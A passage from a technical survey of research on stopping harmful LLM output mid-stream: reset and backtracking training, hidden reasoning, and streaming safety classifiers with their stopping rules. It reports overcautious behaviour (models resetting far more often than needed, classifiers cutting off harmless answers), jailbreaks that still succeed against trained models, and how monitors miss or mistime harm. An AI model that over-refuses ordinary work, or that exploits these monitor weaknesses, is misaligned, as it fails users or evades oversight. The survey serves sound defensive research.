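| Complete safe answer | Safe start, reset, unsafe answer | Carrying on when the text is safe |

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones, and tested them on 1,033 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers, with and without the reset examples, and the share of answers in which the model reset.

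| Model and training | Unsafe, no reset examples | Unsafe, with reset examples | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama, supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The abstract gives Llama's starting point as 6.1 percent, but in the paper's table that figure is Gemma's final result. Llama Guard 2 also graded the answers, so any harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the training data and the results.

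Supervised training alone hardly worked because the models seldom used the reset token. Llama reset in about two of the 1,033 answers, and about 50 of its final answers were unsafe. This is probably partly because each example teaches a reset at only one position, the same weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in training on harmful starts. DPO also trains the model to prefer resetting over continuing the harmful answer, and lowers the probability of continuing.

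After DPO, the models reset far more often than they needed to. Llama trained to reset did so in half its answers, although without that training it gave unsafe answers to only 5.2 percent of the prompts. DPO's preference pairs may explain this, because they penalise a reset from safe text only when an unsafe answer follows. Zhang and colleagues considered adding pairs that penalise a needless reset followed by a safe answer, but left them out for simplicity. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset.

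Resetting also helps when users can ask the same question repeatedly. With ten randomly sampled answers per prompt, the ordinary Llama produced at least one unsafe answer for 66 percent of prompts, compared with 16 percent for the version trained to reset. When researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, training to reset reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 85.0 to 2.6 percent for Llama and from 50.4 to 11.6 percent for Gemma.

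Other jailbreaks still worked. One that evolves long, elaborate prompts succeeded against the trained Llama in 37 percent of attempts, although the model reset in 84.5 percent. These figures add up to 121.5 percent, so the model must have reset and then written something harmful again in at least 21.5 percent of attempts. The jailbreak prompt and the discarded text both remain in the model's context after a reset.

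On the safety prompts, users waited about one second longer on average for the first token that was kept, and the server's useful output per second fell by about 12 percent. Operators can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the slowdown and left safety about the same. This divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148, so a reset with a probability of 99.9 percent would still have a probability of 87 percent. The subtraction mainly suppresses resets that were less probable to begin with.

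### Removing only the faulty stretch

Starting over can discard a lot of good text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several pages of correct code with one offensive comment. Its models write one special token for the category of the violation and another for the number of tokens to go back. Separate software then removes that many tokens from the text shown to the user and adds what the model writes next. As with a reset, the removed text stays in the model's context.

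To make 300,000 training examples, the researchers took safe answers from the model itself and inserted into each a harmful passage that fit the surrounding text. The length of the passage gives the correct number of tokens to delete, and the original answer provides a good continuation. An earlier method of theirs used more generic generated answers and damaged quality. The model trained that way won only 28.2 percent of comparisons against an ordinary one, compared with 49.4 percent when trained on the new data.

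Supervised training on inserted passages doesn't show the model its own mistakes. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, another language model (the critic) checks them for violations, and the reward depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer with no deletion | +1 |
| Violation deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Violation deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
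| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
| Violation left in the answer | −1 |

Suppose the latest passage is a violation with probability v, the rest of the answer is safe, and the model would continue well after a deletion. With these values, deleting the passage earns v − 0.5(1 − v) on average and leaving it earns (1 − v) − v, so deleting is better when v is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. The threshold rises if the continuation is less certain to succeed.

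The reward is also the same whether the model deletes a violation or never writes one. That makes sense if the user sees only the final text. But on a live stream, the reward doesn't discourage the model from writing harmful text and deleting it a moment later.

Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of harmful final answers across the five.

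| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text placed partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28 | 68–81 |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25 | 61–72 |
| Supervised deletion only | 14–17 | 3–6 |
| Supervised deletion and reinforcement learning | 1–2 | 3–7 |

The supervised examples were enough when the test, like the examples, inserted harmful text partway through an answer, but reinforcement learning was needed when the model wrote the harmful text itself. This fits the earlier argument that a model needs practice recovering from states it actually reaches. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, but such tests would reveal little about whether the model deletes too much when a harmless question touches on a sensitive subject.

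With a weaker critic, the models still gave harmful answers to only 2 to 4 percent of harmful requests. That critic judged 82 percent of a set of hand-made examples correctly, compared with about 98 percent for the stronger one.

### Deleting text the user has already read

Restarts and local removal protect the user only if the deleted text was still in a buffer, because on an unbuffered stream the user sees the harmful passage before it disappears.

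The size of this problem depends on how much harmful text the model writes before deleting it. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens in one of their models, harmful answers rose from 1 to 18 percent, not much better than the 22 percent from reinforcement learning without deletion. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting harmful text rather than writing less of it. A user reading an unbuffered stream might have seen at least part of a harmful answer for an estimated 17 percent or so of the harmful requests, though blocking the tokens could itself change what the model writes. When the researchers blocked deletion only in the middle of the answer, the rate was 7 percent.

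The design of Zhang and colleagues keeps users from seeing discarded text by holding back the entire answer until the model has finished. The added wait of one second understates this delay because it measures when the first surviving token appears. A reset can come at any point, so the server can't know that a token will survive until the model stops writing, and every user has to wait for the full answer even if the model never resets.

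A service that holds the whole answer before showing it could also check it with an ordinary classifier. A model that backtracks has the advantages of offering a replacement answer and needing no second model, but these fall well short of making streaming safe.

Some resets do no harm on a live stream. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model discards only "Sure," before it responds safely. But the 12 percent loss of useful output suggests that many resets come later. If the answers averaged 300 tokens and discarded text explains the whole loss, the model discarded an average of 36 tokens per answer. Only half the answers contained a reset, so the average reset discarded about 72 tokens, or several sentences.

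Local removal can work with a shorter buffer, and Sel and colleagues suggest a small one for streaming. The buffer must hold every token from the start of the violation to the point where the model triggers the deletion. For the flour error, six tokens are enough if the model triggers the deletion at token 135, but the buffer must hold 71 if that happens at token 200.

A refusal partway through an answer needs no buffer, but the text before it remains. A model that refuses before the first harmful step, as Yuan and colleagues report theirs does, therefore protects the reader of a live stream better than one that writes several harmful sentences and then deletes them.

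### Hidden reasoning as a buffer

If a service hides a reasoning model's thinking, the model could detect a problem while reasoning and change course before the user sees anything. This adds no delay, because the user is already waiting for the reasoning to finish. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) contrasts such models with ordinary chat models, whose first tokens begin the reply.

Models may not use this opportunity. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied open reasoning models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. They trained a small predictor on the activations at the first token, before any visible thinking, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was about 88 percent.

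A model might need its reasoning to reach even a predictable outcome. But Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. In about 74 percent of the passages where the model appeared to deliberate, it was already firmly committed to refusing or complying. The model could therefore stop during most of its hidden reasoning, but it seldom does.

Some models come close to refusing in their reasoning and then answer anyway. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to estimate how inclined a model was to refuse at each token of its reasoning. In models with poor safety scores, the estimate stayed about as high as in well-trained models until the last few tokens before the answer, then fell sharply. In the well-trained models it fell little or not at all. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the low-scoring models answer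 at once, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

This does not necessarily contradict Ri and colleagues, because a model that reliably loses its tendency to refuse at the end of its reasoning is still predictable from the start. But the weaker models lose it at a bad time, just before the text becomes visible.

Safety training designed for reasoning models helps when the harm is obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two such methods on a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1. Both trained versions were safe in every case where the harmful aim was stated openly. They were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from scattered fragments, though reasoning might have been expected to solve that problem.

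Hidden reasoning also happens only before the answer begins. The model could work out the right amount of flour while thinking, then sample the wrong number, "12", at token 130 of the recipe, when the server may already be sending every token straight to the user.

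## Judging an unfinished answer

When a model doesn't stop by itself, a separate classifier has to catch the harm while the text is still arriving, so it must judge the answer before the ending is written. An answer that opens by describing how burglars get into houses might go on to recommend better locks or explain how to avoid the police.

### Classifiers trained on complete answers

Most moderation classifiers are trained only on complete answers. The simplest way to use one on a stream is to rerun it each time the text grows. To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the complete answers in their FineHarm dataset and tested each on both complete and partial answers.

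They scored the results with F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of this figure for harmful answers and the equivalent figure for harmless answers. The table's last column gives results for the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which Li and colleagues trained specifically for partial answers.

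| Size of classifier | Trained on complete answers, tested on complete | Trained on complete answers, tested on partial | SCM, tested on partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

In Li and colleagues' detailed results, the largest model trained to classify complete answers still caught 98 percent of the harmful ones when it judged partial answers. But it also stopped 37 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 7 percent when it judged them complete. Li and colleagues had expected such a classifier to stop harmful text late, because it judges better with more context.

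The false alarms probably have two causes. The classifier scores a fragment as if it were the whole answer, so the score can't reflect a caveat or refusal that comes later. It also has hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Suppose its score for a harmless answer rises to 0.8 halfway through and ends at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the complete answer would pass, but a service that checks the answer as it streams would already have cut it off.

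*SentGuard* reports the same problem in four widely used classifiers trained on complete answers. On a test set that included models' reasoning, they flagged between 27 and 59 percent of the safe answers at some point, even though they reached F1 scores of 91 to 95 on the complete answers.

### Three training targets for one sentence

To train a classifier on partial answers, developers need a target score for each one. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, and the model's whole answer is "Wait until your neighbour leaves for work, then break the kitchen window." The table shows three possible sets of targets. The second column gives invented counts of how many of 16 alternative endings, sampled from language models, make the answer harmful.

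| Text so far | Harmful endings out of 16 | Full answer's verdict | Boundary detection | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "… leaves for work," | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| "… then break" | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| "… the kitchen window." | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using the full answer's verdict means giving every partial answer the same label as the finished text. In boundary detection, the target is 0 until the text so far is itself harmful, and 1 from then on. In forecasting, the target is the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, which here is the share of endings that are harmful.

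### The full answer's verdict

Sharma and colleagues used the full answer's verdict to train the constitutional classifier that reads a model's output. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

λ × L_NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, used as a regulariser (a term that limits overfitting) with weight λ.

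Kavumba and colleagues object that this target marks neutral openings such as "I" or "The" as harmful whenever they begin a harmful answer. That is true of individual labels, but training averages over many answers. If 100 training answers start with the same words and 30 of them are harmful, the loss is lowest when p is 0.3, so in principle the classifier also learns to forecast how likely an answer is to turn out harmful.

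An opening of more than a few words rarely occurs twice in the training data, so it usually has a single label of 0 or 1, and the classifier has to generalise from similar texts. Its forecast also reflects the share of harmful answers in the training data, which may be much higher than in real traffic.

Sharma and colleagues adapted the estimate pₖ to the fact that a stop is final. If sₖ is the classifier's raw score after k tokens, they used

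pₖ = (1 − ω) × sₖ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₖ)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, pₖ is the highest score so far and can no longer fall. A score of 0.9 at token 10 of a harmless 400-token answer then costs −ln 0.1, or 2.3, at each of the remaining tokens, so the classifier learns to avoid early spikes. Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance. They didn't use the maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then receive a gradient, which can make training unstable.

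### Boundary detection

The SCM learns mainly from labels on individual words, so its target is closer to boundary detection, but Li and colleagues also use the verdict on the whole answer. As each token arrives, a token scorer estimates whether it contributes to harm. During training only, a second scorer judges the whole answer from the model's activations at the last token. The loss has three parts:

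L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_whole + β × L_logic

L_tok and L_whole are cross-entropy losses for the two scorers, and α and β are weights. The third part links the two scorers through the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token:

L_logic = −ln(1 − w + w × m)

where w is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest token score. If w is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The formula works in one direction only. When w is 0.1 and m is 0.9, the loss is just 0.01, so the word labels have to teach the classifier not to flag tokens in harmless answers. Removing the logic term lowered macro F1 by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the size of the model.

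All three sizes of the SCM scored above 95, and on average they stopped a harmful answer after reading 18 percent of its tokens, or about 75 words of a typical harmful answer in FineHarm. The SCM stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first tenth and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent.

Li and colleagues think the SCM picks up cues about what comes next. In one example, an answer says that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a guide to poaching. The monitor responded to the "However", which is harmless in itself.

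These results come from held-out answers in FineHarm, the dataset that also supplied the training data. Fang and colleagues tested the largest SCM on three other sets of answers, where its F1 for harmful answers was 60, 83 and 80, compared with 97 on FineHarm. The word labels, or the kinds of answer in FineHarm, evidently don't carry over well to other data.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's classifier, is a purer case of boundary detection. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two steps for turning verdicts on whole answers into token labels. First, several language models wrote continuations of each partial answer, and the version of Qwen3Guard trained on complete answers judged the results. If it judged at least 85 percent of them unsafe or controversial, a large language model then judged the partial answer alone, under instructions not to guess what would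 follow. The boundary is the first token at which both steps gave an unsafe or controversial verdict, and every token from there on has that label.

In the example sentence, "then break" meets the first condition because 15 of the 16 endings are harmful. But the text so far contains nothing harmful, so the judge should find it harmless, and the boundary falls at "window". The developers added the judge because language models may continue harmfully from a harmless token. That fits the harmful-start tests, in which models rarely switched to refusing once an answer had begun to comply.

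Accuracy falls much less when the labels suit partial answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete answers. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming model scores 81.1, and the complete-answer model of the same size scores 83.9. The developers chose the 85 percent cut-off because it matched human annotations well in early experiments.

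### Forecasting

Kavumba and colleagues call their classifier StreamGuard. They define the value of a partial answer as the expected harmfulness of the finished one:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁…yₜ, rest) ]

where x is the request, y₁…yₜ is the text so far, and O is a judge that scores a finished answer from 0 to 1. The average runs over the ways the rest of the answer might go. Nobody can list them all, so Kavumba and colleagues sample M continuations and average their scores:

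V ≈ (O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M) / M

They used 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. After "Wait until your neighbour leaves for work," ten of the sixteen endings in the example are harmful, and six are harmless, such as "then phone and ask for the spare key". If the judge gives these scores of 1 and 0, the estimate is

(10 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 0.625

With so few samples, the standard error is about 0.12. StreamGuard learns to predict these averages, so it doesn't need to sample when it runs.

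StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream thus start from the same kind of data. StreamGuard uses the average as its target, while Qwen3Guard's developers apply a cut-off and then use a judge to exclude cases where the harm is only predicted.

The table compares the two on the 813 harmful answers in Qwen3Guard's benchmark. A stop is on time if it comes before the first harmful sentence ends. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. The false alarm column covers harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones. For the last two rows, Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average.

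| 8-billion-parameter classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 24 more answers than StreamGuard. The two also differ in their base models and training data, so forecasting may not be the reason for the gap. StreamGuard also isn't fully independent of Qwen3Guard, which judged the sampled continuations. Among smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed fewer answers than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream (4.8 against 6.3 percent) but raised more false alarms (6.0 against 4.9 percent).

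The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8 percent of answers on time when a small Llama model wrote all the continuations, but only 85.9 percent when a small Qwen model did. Kavumba and colleagues warn against using models that continue harmfully from any opening or that refuse too readily. If an operator's own model often switches to refusing after a bad start, continuations from more compliant models would make the forecasts too high.

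Forecasting does have a practical advantage. Its targets are attached to stretches of text rather than numbered tokens, so they can be reused to train models that divide text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues did this with Gemma and Qwen classifiers, and a Gemma version with 1 billion parameters missed only 3.5 percent of the harmful answers. They also needed few labels, because targets on roughly every eighth token worked almost as well as denser ones.

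### Doing without token labels

Fang and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on complete answers already encodes information about harm at each token, because it needs that information to reach its final verdict. Their method, NExT-Guard, reads this information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence.

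They ran complete safe and unsafe examples through the classifier and recorded each feature's highest activation in each example. They then scored feature j by

sⱼ = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

and typically kept the 32 features with the highest scores. As an answer streams, NExT-Guard multiplies the current activation of each of these features by its sⱼ and adds up the results. It stops the answer when the total passes a threshold. This process never uses a label for an individual token.

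NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, while the best other streaming method averaged 77.0. The whole lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 against 63.7. On the other two sets, it averaged about 82 and the other method nearly 84. The results therefore show that a streaming guard doesn't need token labels, but they are weak evidence that it works better without them.

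### Waiting for the end of a sentence

SentGuard decides only when a sentence is complete. In the burglary example, it would wait for the full stop after "window", when little of the meaning is still unclear. *SentGuard* describes a training set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with the harmful ones cut most often around the first unsafe sentence. The classifier learns first from complete answers, then from both complete and partial ones. It can also label a partial answer "uncertain", and an operator may then keep watching or step in.

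Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of harmful answers within their first two sentences. Its false alarm rate averaged 7.41 percent, ranging from under 5 percent to about 15 percent.

On WildGuardTest, a set that includes many jailbreak attempts, training on partial answers raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61.27 to 88.73 percent. Flagging more answers of every kind can't explain much of that gain, because the false alarm rate on this set was only 4.49 percent after the training. It might explain some of it, since the comparison doesn't include the false alarm rate from before.

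### A classifier that judged the request

HaloGuard 2.0 is a boundary detector with 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues first trained it on 478,532 answers, and nearly all the harmful ones were harmful from the first token. A classifier that also receives the request can do well on such data by judging only whether the request looks dangerous.

To check for this shortcut, they built 332 pairs of answers. Each pair answers the same request, but one answer turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent. It never flagged only the safe one. If it had been judging the answers themselves but doing so badly, it should sometimes have made that mistake, so it must have been judging mainly the request they shared. On the harmful answers, its first flag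 came a median of 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

Lenin and colleagues then generated 106,043 more answers, matching safe ones with harmful ones to the same request. About half of the harmful answers start safely. The generating model wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact onset of harm was known. In training, tokens within 16 positions of an onset counted three times as much as others.

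Earlier attempts showed why the matching matters. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts, false alarms halved but recall fell by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. When different models wrote the two halves of each pair, the classifier handled 88 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but its average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16. The classifier had probably learned in part to tell the two models' styles apart.

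The released version averages the weights of the original classifier and a copy trained on the new answers. Its F1 on the six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 percent. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0 on the same sets. This comparison probably favors HaloGuard, because Lenin and colleagues designed the new answers around its mistakes on those test sets. They did keep the test answers out of the training data. The released version still missed 30.1 percent of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

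Gaps of two or three points may not mean much. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4 percent to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1 percent to differences over what counts as harmful.

Averaging the weights also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the averaged model caught 47.6 percent of harm that began partway through an answer, while the retrained copy alone caught 72.6 percent. But the retrained copy's F1 on the public test sets was almost five points lower, so an operator who compared only F1 would choose the averaged model, even though it misses more of this harm.

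### When an early stop counts as a success

Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped almost 90 percent of the harmful answers on time when Kavumba and colleagues tested it. Fang and colleagues, who also tested its timing, conclude that it tends to stop answers before anything harmful has appeared. Both findings can be right because the two tests score timing differently.

The on-time measure doesn't penalize stopping too soon, so a worse classifier can score higher on it. Training StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores raised its on-time rate from 92.6 to 95.1 percent, but false alarms rose by half, and its average F1 on six sets of complete answers fell from 81.9 to 79.0.

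The benchmark also gives a classifier few opportunities to stop too soon, because only about 73 of its 813 answers have any sentence before the harmful one. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9 percent of the answers on time, and its first flag fell inside the harmful sentence in nearly 86 percent. The difference suggests that it stopped about 4 percent, or some 30 answers, before the harmful sentence. That would be around four in ten of the 73 answers that had an earlier sentence. This estimate is rough, because the two figures may come from different versions of the classifier, but it agrees with what Fang and colleagues found.

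Fang and colleagues measured each stop as a fraction of the answer's length and compared the distribution of stops across their 300 answers with the distribution of onsets. NExT-Guard's distribution closely matched that of the onsets, while the stops of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the SCM were concentrated nearer the start. Matching distributions don't prove that the individual stops were well timed. If harm begins a tenth of the way into one answer and halfway into another, a classifier could stop the first answer halfway through and the second a tenth of the way in. Both stops would be mistimed, but the distributions would match exactly.

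The test may also favour NExT-Guard, because the annotators marked only explicitly harmful tokens. By that standard, stopping after "Wait until your neighbour leaves for work," counts as premature, even if the classifier has correctly predicted what comes next.

SentGuard measures the share of harmful answers caught within their first two sentences. A flag in the first sentence therefore counts as a success even if the harm starts in the fifth. The accompanying false alarm rate provides some check on such early flags.

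These timing tests use only harmful answers, so they can't distinguish a good prediction from a lucky guess. Telling them apart requires harmless answers to the same requests, ideally with the same openings. The pairs that Lenin and colleagues built come closest to this, and they show that at least one classifier stopped answers early because of the request. The same process produced HaloGuard's later training data, so the pairs would test other classifiers more fairly than HaloGuard. Without similar results for Qwen3Guard-Stream and the SCM, it is unclear whether those two predict harm or react to alarming words.

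### Whether predicted harm justifies a stop

Even a correct prediction doesn't have to lead to an immediate stop, because the service can wait and see whether the harm arrives. Let V be the probability that the answer will turn harmful. Let D be the average harm that would still reach the user from such an answer if the service waited, either because the classifier reacts late or because it misses the onset altogether. Let C be the cost of cutting off a harmless answer. Stopping now is better than waiting if

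V × D > (1 − V) × C

After "leaves for work", V is 0.625, so stopping is justified only if D is more than 0.6 times C. After "then break", V is 0.94, and D only needs to be more than about 0.07 times C. Waiting for those two words makes a wrong stop much less likely and reveals nothing useful to a burglar.

If the service holds text in a buffer until the classifier has checked it, and the classifier rarely misses an onset, D is close to zero and waiting is almost always better. Stopping early makes the most sense when text goes straight to the screen and a few sentences could do serious harm, as in the weapons tests where 128 extra tokens made a working classifier appear to fail.

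The operator also needs a value of V that holds for its own traffic. StreamGuard's forecasts come from other models' continuations, which Kavumba and colleagues sampled only for unsafe requests. Before stopping answers based on a forecast, an operator would have to measure how often answers with the same score turn out to be harmless. If the score mostly reflects the request, as it did in the first version of HaloGuard, stopping the answer is effectively a late prompt check and will likewise block harmless answers to alarming questions.

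## When to stop: thresholds, delay and the text already shown

A streaming classifier produces a score for each token or sentence, and a separate stopping rule determines which scores end the answer. Two services can therefore run the same classifier and stop an answer at different points. How much of the answer the user has seen by then also depends on how fast the classifier runs and whether the server holds back any text.

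### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop the answer at the first score over a threshold. Sharma and colleagues used it for their first output classifier. Under this rule, one mistaken high score is enough to end a harmless answer.

Li and colleagues instead count flagged tokens and stop the answer at the k-th, using validation data to choose a k from 1 to 10. The count never resets, even when unflagged tokens come in between, so a long harmless answer is more likely to reach k than a short one. If each token in a harmless answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged and k is 5, the rule stops 0.3 percent of harmless 100-token answers and 37 percent of harmless 400-token ones.

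Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flags in a row, and Kavumba and colleagues used the same rule when they tested StreamGuard on answers.

The fourth rule compares the threshold with an average of recent scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Sharma and colleagues trained a probe on raw scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one stray high score couldn't mark a whole answer as harmful. When the probe runs on live text, they use an exponential moving average:

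new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × new score

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Old scores fade gradually, and the server stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 scores the first eight tokens of two answers. The first answer is about photography and twice uses "shoot", which Lenin and colleagues list as a word that causes false alarms. The second answer becomes harmful at token 3.

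- Harmless answer: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1
- Harmful answer: 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9

| Rule | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| First score over 0.7 | Stops at token 3 | Stops at token 3 |
| Two flags in a row | No stop | Stops at token 4 |
| Third flagged token | No stop yet | Stops at token 5 |
| Average of the last four scores over 0.7 | No stop | Stops at token 6 |

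The three slower rules let the photography answer through, but they also let through one to three more harmful tokens in the other answer. The counting rule would still stop the photography answer if "shoot" appeared a third time.

Lenin and colleagues combine two of these rules in HaloGuard 2.0, which stops an answer after one score of at least 0.975 or two in a row of at least 0.70. They required any rule for the English model to be able to stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Rules that need long runs of high scores or averages over many tokens can't do this, but the failure has little effect on benchmark scores because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. Their multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

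Sharma and colleagues expect harmful content to score consistently high over many tokens. That is reasonable for detailed help with weapons, which takes more than a few words. But a general-purpose classifier may also have to catch a one-word "Yes" to someone who asks whether to hurt a classmate.

A threshold that works for one kind of text may work less well for another. Lenin and colleagues chose one pair of thresholds for all six test sets. Tuning them separately for each set would have raised the average F1 by about three points, but in real use there is no way to know which test set a request resembles.

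A threshold is also useful only if the scores take intermediate values. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1 percent of harmless cases, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

### Training for a decision that cannot be reversed

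Because a stop is final, whether the first-score rule has ended an answer by token t depends only on the highest score so far:

max(s₁, …, sₜ) > threshold

Sharma and colleagues came to train their output classifier on this cumulative maximum, the highest score so far, so that it would avoid early spikes. Training on each score separately barely penalizes such spikes. In a harmless 400-token answer that scores 0.01 everywhere else, a score of 0.9 at token 10 raises the average loss only from 0.010 to 0.016. If the loss at each token is calculated from the cumulative maximum instead, the average is 2.25.

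The cumulative maximum matches only the first-score rule. If a rule requires two flags in a row, a lone spike doesn't stop the answer, so training the classifier to avoid one gains nothing. With a sliding average, the decision to stop depends on the highest average so far. Training for *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes close to this, because it gives the most weight to the tokens where the average is highest. Sharma and colleagues justify that weighting by pointing out that a single flag blocks everything after it.

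### How false alarms add up

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless token in 100,000, the errors are independent and the first flag ends the answer, the share of harmless 1,000-token answers it stops is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

Neighbouring scores are correlated, however, because the text scored at token 501 is the text scored at token 500 plus one token. A classifier that misclassifies a passage will probably do so for many tokens in a row, so the same number of false flags affects fewer answers than if the scores were independent.

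Suppose that after one falsely flagged token, the next is also falsely flagged 95 percent of the time. False flags then come in runs that average 20 tokens. The table shows the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that would be stopped if the overall rate were still 1 false flag per 100,000 tokens.

| Rule | Independent errors | Runs averaging 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |
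| Two flags in a row | 0.00001 percent | 0.05 percent |

For the first-flag rule, 1 percent is close to the worst case, because the share of answers stopped by mistake can't exceed 1,000 × 0.00001, no matter how the errors are related. If false flags always covered a whole answer, the share would be only 0.001 percent.

The same dependence removes most of the benefit of waiting for a second flag. If errors were independent, waiting would make false stops 100,000 times rarer. But when errors come in runs, 95 percent of runs contain a second flag, so waiting prevents only about 5 percent of false stops.

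Results from Lenin and colleagues suggest that real errors are far from independent. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected if they were spread evenly over 300-token answers. At the first token, harmless answers that the classifier went on to flag scored 0.59, while other harmless answers scored 0.24, which also suggests that the classifier was judging the request.

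The false alarm rate per token therefore poorly predicts how many answers a service will wrongly cut off. The operator has to run the complete rule on whole answers and count the stops. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds this way, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1 percent on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Even a few checks per answer can cause many false stops. Na tested ResponseGuard, a classifier that rereads the answer at the end of each sentence and stops it if the score reaches 0.5. It interrupted 95.0 percent of harmful answers and withheld 87.7 percent of the harmful text, but it also interrupted 28.5 percent of harmless answers. Ten independent checks per answer would produce that last rate if each were wrong only 3.3 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.56 lowered the first two figures only slightly, to 94.3 and 87.5 percent. Na does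 not report how many harmless answers were interrupted at the higher threshold, so it is unclear how much the change would help.

### How many tokens get out during a check

Suppose the server sends each token as soon as the model writes it, while the classifier checks it in parallel. Kavumba and colleagues describe the delay by the ratio

ρ = r / g

where r is the time the classifier needs for a decision and g is the time the model needs to write a token. The number of further tokens the user receives while the classifier is deciding is

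⌈ρ⌉ − 1

where ⌈ρ⌉ means ρ rounded up to a whole number.

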